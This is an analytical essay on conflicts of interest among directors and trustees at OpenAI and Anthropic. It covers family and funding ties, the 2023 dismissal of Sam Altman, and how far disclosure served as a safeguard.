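In March 2017, when OpenAI was still only a charity, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The grant bought no equity, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), so it would not have broken a no-equity rule.

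Employer ties usually cause concern because a company or its investors pay the overseer's employer. Here Karnofsky's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid OpenAI, so it had no financial reason to keep OpenAI happy. If anything, OpenAI had a reason to please Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy wrote that it avoids providing too much of any grantee's budget, partly because the grantee could come to answer mainly to its funder, but it thought OpenAI had enough other funding.

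Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano became one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI developer, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted its criteria best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It also discussed the grant with its technical advisers before recommending it. At least two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not name the advisers it consulted, so readers of the disclosure could not tell whether these two took part in the decision.

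Open Philanthropy saw some of this closeness as an advantage because it expected the two staffs' existing informal relationships and shared location in San Francisco to help them communicate. A director who lives with two of the researchers may hear about problems that management would leave out of a board paper, but he may also find it harder to vote against his housemates.

The grant's size attracted criticism at the time. Open Philanthropy said the main benefit was its partnership with OpenAI rather than the work the money would pay for. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that anyone who believed this account could not also believe that Open Philanthropy simply wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other organisation could absorb it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was far larger than its others in the field, and wrote that it would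 be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking on this matter".

Hoffman complained about the price, but his complaint also makes the family tie more important. If most of the $30 million bought influence over OpenAI's safety and governance, then Karnofsky's judgment was a large part of what Open Philanthropy was paying for, and the family tie could have affected that judgment.

Little is public about how he used the seat. People who later discussed it with him or his colleagues said that he pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that confidentiality kept them from giving details. No vote in which he favoured the Amodeis is publicly known.

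### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic's staff

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. She joined OpenAI the following year, and she and her brother both became vice presidents there while Karnofsky was an outside director. By 2020, he was therefore overseeing his wife and brother-in-law.

A stock exchange would probably not have considered Karnofsky independent. OpenAI's own 2019 rule depended on financial stakes, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, acquired equity in OpenAI. The company's announcement of the rule did not explain whether a spouse's stake counted as the director's. If it counted, Karnofsky had to sit out votes on matters such as payouts to investors and employees; otherwise he could vote on them even when his own household would receive some of the money.

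The public disclosure did not reflect these changes. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that from August 2017 the grantmaker generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones, because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that were already public knowledge or important to the case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure remained public, but in 2020 it still described an engagement to a researcher's sister and did not mention the marriage or that she had become a vice president.

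The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 they and five colleagues launched Anthropic, with Moskovitz among its early investors. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, took his seat. Karnofsky's marriage had given him a reason to be lenient with OpenAI's management, but once his wife was building a rival company, it gave him a reason to be hard on OpenAI, or at least curious about its plans. Leaving was the only real remedy, since a director can hardly recuse himself from every decision that matters to a competitor.

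Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of its technical staff. The company did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it after he updated his LinkedIn profile (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He works on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier, as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote about how companies could use similar voluntary commitments to reduce the risks from AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

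The husband of Anthropic's president works for the company. As an employee, he has no formal power to check its management, and he doesn't claim to be disinterested, so the job breaks no promise. But he helps write the policy that trustees and directors can use to judge whether the company is being careful.

### How much the marriage is worth

Daniela Amodei is one of Anthropic's seven founders, each of whom holds between 231 million and 244 million shares (Gerut 2026, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). At the offering price of $83, her holding was worth $19 billion to $20 billion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, which added more than $6.5 billion to its value, over two hundred times the grant that put her husband on OpenAI's board. In 2026 she also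 received awards that Gerut values at about $505 million if Anthropic is worth $2 trillion. Some of these pay out over several years, and only while she stays at the company.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the company's registration statement calls the pledge "voluntary, revocable" (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*). Even if Daniela Amodei gives away the full 80%, she would keep stock worth about $4 billion at the offering price, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost her household about $400 million.

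Karnofsky is the husband of one Anthropic director and the brother-in-law of another, so the SEC's disclosure rule for related persons covers his employment. Anthropic has to report his compensation, including stock, if it exceeds $120,000. His pay is likely to be trivial compared with the value of the shares his wife owns.

### What Karnofsky told his critics

By 2023 Karnofsky was considering full-time work on AI safety standards that companies would at first enforce themselves. Critics objected that someone with his family ties should not be shaping such standards. They argued that companies can design self-regulation to look helpful and prevent government regulation, and that a conflict of interest can lead someone to go along with this through bias and self-deception.

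Karnofsky said publicly that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. After one complaint, he edited a post to mention her equity explicitly. He declined to give the amount, which he thought readers did not need. He accepted that the interest might be affecting his views, but he objected when people assumed his marriage meant he must agree with Anthropic on a particular question.

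He also argued that he was only giving advice, as were many AI company employees whose conflicts were more direct than his. This is a fair point about 2023, but it doesn't apply to his years on OpenAI's board, when he had a vote. His other defence was that he would pause AI development worldwide if the choice were his, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's shares or leave it unchanged.

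An adviser who argues against his own financial interest is usually more credible, and a worldwide pause would surely hurt Anthropic's shareholders. Safety standards would less obviously hurt them. A standard that resembled a policy Anthropic already followed would cost Anthropic less than its rivals and could even help it. Karnofsky also judged the effect on the shares himself, and critics were worried about him making this kind of judgment.

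His refusal to give an amount looks worse in hindsight. Someone who knows only that a spouse has significant equity can't tell whether the household would lose $100,000 or $1 billion if the company slowed down. Anthropic's registration statement made an estimate possible in October 2026.

According to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, in which Karnofsky discussed his move to Anthropic, his marriage gave him a big financial stake in the company and made it impossible for anyone to see him as independent wherever he worked. This makes sense as a reason for taking the job, because he had little appearance of independence left to lose. The same problem applies to the years before he took it, including his time at Carnegie.

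### Shivon Zilis and Elon Musk

Zilis, a venture capitalist who specialised in AI, began advising OpenAI in 2016 and joined its board in 2020. She also worked for Musk, first at his car company, Tesla, and then as an executive at Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Musk, an estranged co-founder of OpenAI, had left its board in February 2018 and held no equity in the company. When OpenAI made Zilis a director, it knew that she earned her living from him.

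In July 2022 Business Insider reported, citing court documents, that Zilis had given birth to twins in November 2021 and that Musk was their father. OpenAI's leaders apparently learned this only when the story was about to appear. For roughly eight months, then, the other directors had no chance to decide whether it mattered that the father of a colleague's children had his own plans for AI. When they found out, they let her stay. She left in March 2023, the month Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

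Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped fund by turning it into a business. After a trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding.

The lawsuit also made public messages between Musk and Zilis. In February 2018, as Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, Zilis asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI to keep information flowing or start to distance herself. He told her to stay close. Written evidence that someone considered using a position at an AI company to benefit an outsider is unusual. But Zilis was an adviser then. She became a director two years later and had the twins almost four years later, and the exchange does not show that she passed on anything confidential from the board. It reflects her working relationship with Musk more than the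 family tie. OpenAI knew about the working relationship but not the family tie.

A list of disqualifying relatives would not have covered Zilis's tie to Musk. He was not her husband or, as far as anyone has reported, a member of her household at the time, and neither Nasdaq's rule nor the federal ethics statute counts the other parent of one's children as a relative. The federal statute would have covered the tie only because she worked for his company.

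### Brother and sister on Anthropic's board

Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's seven-seat board, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, also sits on it. They also have two of the seven votes in the founders' company, which has the largest say over the directors whom the Trust doesn't elect. Both are executives with very large stakes and neither claims to be disinterested, so their relationship is a concern only if it weakens the people who do claim to be disinterested.

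A family tie might affect oversight through Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee, which can contest the Trust's choice for one of its seats. If the trustees gave that seat to someone who wanted to replace her brother as chief executive, she would help decide whether to contest the appointment.

Her financial interest in that decision would be the same as any other founder's, because their stakes are almost identical. At many companies the president is the obvious successor to the chief executive and may not mind seeing the incumbent challenged, though a president who is also the chief executive's sister is more likely to mind. The trustees are no less disinterested as a result, but the person best placed to resist one of their decisions has a family reason to do so.

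Anthropic has some protection against this. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, as KSL reported. Neither sibling is on the board's safety and risk committee, which consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trustees can also appoint the rest of their majority without asking the nominating committee.

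At least one trustee has had personal ties to Anthropic's founders. Six years before Anthropic's board picked Christiano as one of the first five trustees, he had lived with the chief executive and the chief executive's future brother-in-law. Delaware's judges have held that friendship alone is not enough to cast doubt on a director's independence, and having shared a house is probably a weaker tie than co-owning a plane. Nothing suggests that Christiano went easy on Anthropic in his eight or so months as a trustee. Still, the only kind of independence Anthropic promised was that trustees would be "financially disinterested", which does not rule out friendships with its executives.

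### Was disclosure enough?

Karnofsky's interest was nearly his own because it belonged to his wife. It was also the only one of these ties that anyone could have valued in dollars, at least once she had equity. It mattered most when OpenAI's board considered the two Amodeis' pay, promotion or budgets, and it pushed him towards leniency until they left. Zilis's tie was harder to measure and contain. Musk was both her employer and a potential competitor to OpenAI, so his interests could bear on its hiring, fundraising and research plans, and could favour a decision that hurt it. Even if the two had been equally open about their relationships, hers would still have been harder to manage.

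The best argument for relying on disclosure is that in 2017 very few people both understood the risks of advanced AI and had money or time to devote to them, and many of them knew each other. A board that excluded everyone with a friend or relative in the field might have had directors who were impartial but knew nothing about AI. Publishing the ties let Open Philanthropy's readers judge the grant for themselves, and OpenAI must have known about the ties because its staff reviewed the page before publication.

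That argument justifies putting Karnofsky on the board, but not doing so without further steps to address the conflict. Open Philanthropy told readers who his housemates were, but did not list any decisions from which he would recuse himself. A federal official with a comparable conflict would have needed a written waiver recording who had accepted the conflict and why. OpenAI's public documents contain no equivalent for Karnofsky, or for Zilis after July 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether the board handled either conflict well or merely tolerated it.

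Secrecy did more harm in Zilis's case than the outdated disclosure did in Karnofsky's, because it kept her colleagues from deciding whether she should stay on the board. But once they knew, they had much the same information that OpenAI had about Karnofsky in 2017, and they also kept her on. Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2020, the board could have done so simply by asking Karnofsky to leave the room whenever it discussed his wife's pay.

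## Did outside ties compromise the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he quit in protest, as Fortune (2023) reported. Employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and on 21 November the board decided to rehire both men. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman then left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

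The board had six members, so it would have split evenly if any one of the four who voted to remove Altman had opposed it. One of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was an employee with equity in the company. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and D'Angelo, were outside directors who counted as independent under OpenAI's no-equity rule. All three had outside ties that the rule did not cover. Critics of the dismissal suspected Toner and McCauley of favouring Anthropic, while D'Angelo ran a business that bought from OpenAI and competed with it.

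### Helen Toner and her employer's main donor

Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. She had previously been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which in January 2019 recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy's public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists her among the founding staff and mentions her previous job at Open Philanthropy. CSET's first head, Jason Matheny, later became one of Anthropic's first trustees.

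Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, bringing its total support for the centre to almost $102 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, put the centre's funding from all sources at just "over $100 million" after the August grant. One donor had therefore provided nearly all of the funding for the centre where Toner worked.

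Helen Toner's ties were public when she joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. OpenAI (2021) mentioned her work at Open Philanthropy when it announced her appointment, and Altman praised her "emphasis on safety". She replaced Holden Karnofsky, her former manager.

Toner did have an indirect financial link to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the think tank that employed Toner. But she would have gained financially from firing Altman only if the dismissal made Anthropic more valuable, Moskovitz passed some of the gain to CSET, and some of that reached her as salary or job security. Moskovitz was already very rich from Facebook, and according to The Hoya, CSET had enough money to last through 2025, so her expected gain was probably close to zero.

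She might instead have wanted to please Open Philanthropy, regardless of the effect on Anthropic's value. But that assumes Open Philanthropy wanted Altman gone, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. Karnofsky's household held equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not clear that even he would have gained financially from wrecking OpenAI.

The legal tests mostly don't cover a tie like this one. The federal ethics statute would impute Georgetown's interests to Toner, but not those of Open Philanthropy, which she had left by early 2019. A Delaware judge could weigh the old job, the grants and the link to Karnofsky together. But Toner was deciding whether to fire Altman, who had no comparable connection with her former employer, whereas the director in *Marchand*, the ice cream case, had to decide whether to sue a member of the family he was grateful to.

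Toner had a more personal and immediate reason to vote against Altman than her employer's grants. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that credited Anthropic with avoiding "stoking the flames of AI hype" by delaying its chatbot, and argued that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to hurry. Altman told her that she had harmed OpenAI, then tried to persuade other directors to remove her, according to a Wall Street Journal interview reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. No conflict-of-interest rule covers a grievance like this.

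The quarrel over Toner's paper also supports the directors' account of the dismissal. When they compared their accounts, they concluded that Altman had given one of them the false impression that another wanted Toner removed. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and he once told Altman he supported removing her. He still voted with her to remove Altman the following month.

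### Tasha McCauley's charity boards

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, before Anthropic existed. Her outside ties were to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people in the movement give priority to the risks of advanced AI. She was a trustee of Effective Ventures UK from 2021 until early 2024, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, a post on the movement's forum. The charity and its American sister hosted the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, also lists McCauley on its board.

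The closest link to Anthropic was through the sister charity, whose interim chief executive, Zach Robinson, was one of Anthropic's trustees in November 2023. An OpenAI overseer and an Anthropic overseer therefore held senior posts in two charities that worked closely together.

Robinson was also supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and British charities rarely pay their trustees, so it's hard to see how McCauley would have made money from this connection. Neither McCauley nor Toner is publicly known to hold a stake in Anthropic. The tie may have affected whom McCauley trusted and which arguments she had heard most often, but a no-equity rule doesn't address that kind of influence.

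### Adam D'Angelo and Poe

D'Angelo's tie was the most direct. He founded and runs the question-and-answer site Quora and put $20 million of his own money into it. Quora's chatbot service, Poe, lets people use models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor. Quora therefore paid OpenAI for access to its models while competing with ChatGPT for the same users. In the month of the dismissal, OpenAI announced the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots that resembled part of Poe.

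D'Angelo had opposing interests because Quora was both a competitor and a customer of OpenAI. A slower OpenAI would have been a weaker competitor, but a collapsing one would have left Quora's Poe platform without some of its most popular models. In an interview summarised by Best of AI, he called Quora a "big customer" of OpenAI and denied that the two companies competed. He may have been sincere, but a customer can want lower prices or different products from its supplier, and the supplier's chief executive has a lot of influence over both.

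After returning to OpenAI, Altman defended D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been open about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had even offered to leave the board, according to Fortune (2023). Altman had little reason to flatter D'Angelo so soon after the vote, although the two did have to work together afterwards.

D'Angelo did not recuse himself from the dismissal. He may have helped start it, since Sutskever later testified that D'Angelo "most likely" asked him to write down his complaints. No public evidence shows that D'Angelo acted for Quora's benefit. But whoever ran OpenAI would set its prices and product plans, so he had a stronger reason to sit out the vote than either Toner or McCauley.

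D'Angelo also had links to Moskovitz. He had been chief technology officer of Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, and he invested in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded after Facebook. These links are more direct than Toner's former job at a grantmaker that Moskovitz funds. If her connection is enough to suspect her of helping Anthropic, D'Angelo should be suspected too, even though he had no known role in effective altruism.

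### The merger talks with Anthropic

In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost the following year. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him to confirm that Toner and Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and that she and her brother Dario were with Anthropic. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he agreed, though he was vague about Toner's and Karnofsky's ties to Open Philanthropy. Eddy also asked about Karnofsky's association with Anthropic, but Karnofsky did not join the company until fourteen months after Altman's dismissal.

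She then turned to the weekend after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors, probably on the Saturday, about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic under Anthropic's leaders. The directors then had a call with Anthropic that included both Amodeis. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive" and Toner as "the most supportive". Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

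Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute reported that he identified her as the person who suggested the merger, which goes further than his testimony. Toner replied on X that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disputed his memory of the other directors' views. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But much of his testimony was damaging to OpenAI's chief executive, so he was not simply repeating the company's case.

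Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, published that week, gives the talks a more ordinary explanation. It reports that the board approached Dario Amodei, who had led research teams at OpenAI before starting Anthropic, about a merger as part of an effort to make him chief executive. The board also approached at least three other people about the job: the former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Scale AI's Alex Wang, and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became interim chief executive.

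In testimony played at the 2026 trial, Toner confirmed that the board had discussed the merger and making Amodei chief executive. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to The Verge's live coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026). According to *OpenAI Chaos*, Vocolife's summary of news coverage, the executive team was by then threatening to resign, and Mira Murati, the technology chief the board had made interim chief executive, no longer wanted the post. Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

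The talks are weak evidence about why the directors fired Altman, because they began after the vote. If the directors had planned to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have checked beforehand whether Anthropic could accept, and they would have had little reason to appoint Murati first. Sutskever, when asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director that November, said he had heard only speculation. Messages between Toner and Anthropic about replacing Altman, sent before 17 November, would be much stronger evidence of the directors' motives, but none have become public.

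The talks show that most of the board was willing to consider giving a competitor control of OpenAI. A merger would probably have hurt D'Angelo's business interest, since it would have combined two of Poe's suppliers and left Quora with less room to bargain. Yet Sutskever remembered no director other than himself opposing the idea.

### The directors' own explanation

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have all said the board dismissed Altman because he was dishonest. Toner said in 2024 that all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). In her trial testimony, she said she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

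McCauley gave similar testimony, as reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026). She listed Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board, and she described "repeated crisis events". The directors also complained that Altman had not been candid about his own interest in an OpenAI investment fund.

Testimony from people who had not voted on the dismissal partly supported the directors. Shivon Zilis, who left the board eight months before the dismissal, testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned that it had no notice of ChatGPT's release, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She is close to Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but she also sent Altman a friendly message after his dismissal. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, but she wanted him back and thought the board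 had not followed a process that people could trust.

Sutskever's part in the dismissal is the best evidence against a plot to help Anthropic. He had no known ties to Anthropic and disliked the idea of joining it. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. When the outside directors asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought firing Altman was the right response. Toner likewise testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns.

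Conflicts of interest may have helped bring about the dismissal by prompting earlier departures from the board. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that several departures had produced one, though he could not remember who had left. Zilis and the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman both left in March 2023, Hoffman because he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology. If both had stayed, the board would have had eight members, and the four votes for dismissal would not have been a majority.

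The directors investigated badly. Sutskever took most or all of his screenshots from Murati and did not check her stories with the people involved. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner acknowledged that Altman and Brockman had no chance to give their side before the vote. A decision already made for some hidden reason could explain this conduct, but so could fear of Altman's influence. Sutskever testified that he did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

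### What WilmerHale found

After the crisis, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI released a summary but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, not the report itself.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. The firm found that the directors removed Altman because of a loss of trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they acted hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, though the board was entitled to fire him. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

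OpenAI's new leadership had little reason to protect Toner and McCauley. Publishing a finding that either woman had acted for Anthropic would have helped Altman a great deal, and the lawyers' summary contains no such finding. But the summary does not mention Anthropic at all, and outsiders can't tell how hard the lawyers looked without seeing the full report. D'Angelo was also still on the board, so a finding that conflicts of interest had tainted the vote would have embarrassed a sitting director. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

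The review makes it harder to claim that the directors fired Altman out of fear of AI, which Toner had denied from the start. But concerns about candour and safety partly overlapped. Sutskever's memo included an allegation that Altman had lied about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through OpenAI's internal safety board, though Sutskever later admitted that he had known this only second-hand. Directors who depend on management for information can't supervise safety if they don't believe what management tells them, so a safety-minded director had more reason than most to care about Altman's honesty.

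### Who stood to gain

Sutskever had the clearest financial reason to keep Altman, because firing a popular chief executive put the value of Sutskever's own shares at risk. If financial interest had decided the votes, he should have been the hardest of the four to persuade, but he wanted Altman removed. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer stopped him from revealing what it was worth. D'Angelo had money at stake through Quora, but it is unclear whether he stood to gain or lose from the dismissal. No one has identified any significant financial gain for Toner or McCauley.

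The charge that Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman for financial gain fits the facts poorly. Two directors who didn't share their ties voted the same way, and one of those two had wanted Altman gone long before the vote. The ties could still have influenced Toner and McCauley, since people can be biased without expecting to profit.

D'Angelo kept his seat even though he had the clearest commercial conflict. Altman presented the tie as a qualification, saying that Quora was a large customer and that OpenAI had "found it helpful to have customer representation on our Board" (quoted by 9to5Mac, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), Taylor, the new chair, was by February 2024 running Sierra, a start-up that made customer-service chatbots and bought from OpenAI, and he promised to recuse himself where the two companies' interests overlapped. Two of the board's three directors at that point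 ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

A company can reasonably accept such conflicts if directors disclose them and stay out of the relevant decisions. But Hoffman had left the year before simply because he wanted to invest in companies like these. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, but its summary gave no details of the change. The choice of who left in November 2023 was evidently not meant to remove the director with the largest outside business interest.

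### Shared beliefs

The departing directors' beliefs drew more open hostility than their finances. During the crisis, the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla attacked the board's "religion of 'effective altruism'", which he thought could have delayed the benefits of AI. That description did not fit the whole board, since D'Angelo had never publicly identified with the movement. Toner had once been active in it but told the Wall Street Journal that she had started to distance herself.

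A financial interest can let a director gain from a decision she knows is bad for the charity, whereas a belief changes which decision she thinks is good for it. If Toner thought Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI, she could have favoured the merger believing it would serve OpenAI's mission. She might have been wrong, but she would have been doing a charity director's job. Recusal would make no sense as a remedy, because OpenAI would have to exclude people from votes about safety for taking safety seriously. A better safeguard would be to appoint directors who disagree with one another.

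The distinction is less clear when a few donors fund most of a field. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, her employer depended on its grants, and its executive director had held her board seat before her. Someone in that position may feel that her career depends on sharing Open Philanthropy's outlook, even if nobody tells her so. This is a fair reason to want fewer directors from one circle, but it is not evidence that those ties influenced her vote. D'Angelo and Sutskever reached the same decision without depending on Open Philanthropy.

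It can be hard to infer a director's motive from a remark. When a lawyer for OpenAI warned that the dismissal could destroy the company, Toner replied that this "would actually be consistent with the mission", which startled some of the executives present. Someone who wanted Anthropic to win could have said this. Toner explained her reply by saying that the lawyer was trying to intimidate the directors into resigning, and that OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity did not necessarily require the company to survive. Sutskever thought she was wrong in that situation, but he testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

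## Do the Anthropic trustees' employers depend on money linked to Anthropic?

All five of Anthropic's founding trustees ran organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy or from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy helps to fund. Open Philanthropy is itself funded by Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor whose shares could gain or lose value because of the trustees' decisions. Critics of Altman's dismissal traced a similar link from Moskovitz, through Open Philanthropy, to Helen Toner's think tank.

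Some of these organisations depended heavily on that money, but in 2023 very little of it depended on Anthropic. Four of the five trustees have since left. Anthropic has become rich enough to be a huge donor itself, so the charities that the company and its staff will fund matter more for today's trustees than the company's early investors do.

### Investors who give their money away

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety research, led the round. Moskovitz and a charity, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also took part. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, though he has said he is open to improving it. He thinks Moskovitz's policy is similar. One critic replied that owning shares in an AI company can make it socially harder to speak out against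 that company later.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and its charitable arm gave money to several groups that Open Philanthropy also funded. FTX went bankrupt that November. Mathews and Goldman reported that its administrators raised $884 million from the Anthropic stake in 2024 to repay customers. Two founding trustees worked for organisations that had taken FTX money. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, where Zach Robinson ran the American charity, agreed to pay the bankrupt estate about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX had collapsed ten months before Anthropic named its trustees, so neither man could have expected more money from it.

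Moskovitz held his stake longer. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Pollard (2026) noted in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that a spokesperson told The New York Times the couple made the transfer in 2025 to avoid personally profiting. The couple have not disclosed the nonprofit's name.

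The transfer addressed the donors' conflict of interest, but not that of the charities they support. Moskovitz and Tuna could once have kept any profit from Anthropic, but now it must go to a nonprofit. A charity that hopes for their support therefore has, if anything, more reason to want the shares to rise. While the nonprofit remains unnamed, outsiders can't check whether it gives money to a trustee's employer.

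### What the trustees' employers received

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through a foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Some of the money also reaches charities through GiveWell. The table covers these routes for seven trustees. "Not established" means the amount could be large or zero.

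| Trustee | Employer | Money from Moskovitz and Tuna's network | Share of the employer's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation | More than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | About 4% |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action | About $200 million by late 2025 | Well above 5% |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Clinton Health Access Initiative | GiveWell grants for several programmes | Not established |
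| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, then the Centre for Effective Altruism | Open Philanthropy was the largest funder | Most of the Centre's income |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | At least $265,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2022 | Not established |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy grants for AI policy work | Not established |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Not established | Not established |

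Three of the founding trustees also had earlier ties to the funders. Robinson had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on AI. Anthropic's board evidently drew many of its candidates from people one couple's philanthropy had employed or supported. Few people were qualified in 2023, but only a narrow range of donors supported those who were.

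Carnegie's best-documented link to Anthropic was Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president. He was a visiting scholar at Carnegie while Cuéllar was its president, and later joined Anthropic.

### How much of that money depended on Anthropic

Of the charities with known figures, Evidence Action, which runs deworming and safe water programmes, most clearly relies on these donors. It started in 2013, so their $200 million averages about $17 million a year. That would be less than 5% of its income only if the charity took in more than $330 million a year, and it is much smaller than that. Bahl, its chief executive, had good reason not to upset Moskovitz and Tuna.

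She had much less reason to worry about Anthropic's value. Fortune put the couple's wealth at $20 billion, so their $500 million stake was 2.5% of it. If they cut every grant by the same percentage that their wealth fell, Anthropic's total collapse would have cost Evidence Action about $420,000 a year. A Trust decision that delayed one model by a few months would have cost it a small fraction of that. In 2023, when Bahl became a trustee, Anthropic was worth far less, so the effect would have been even smaller.

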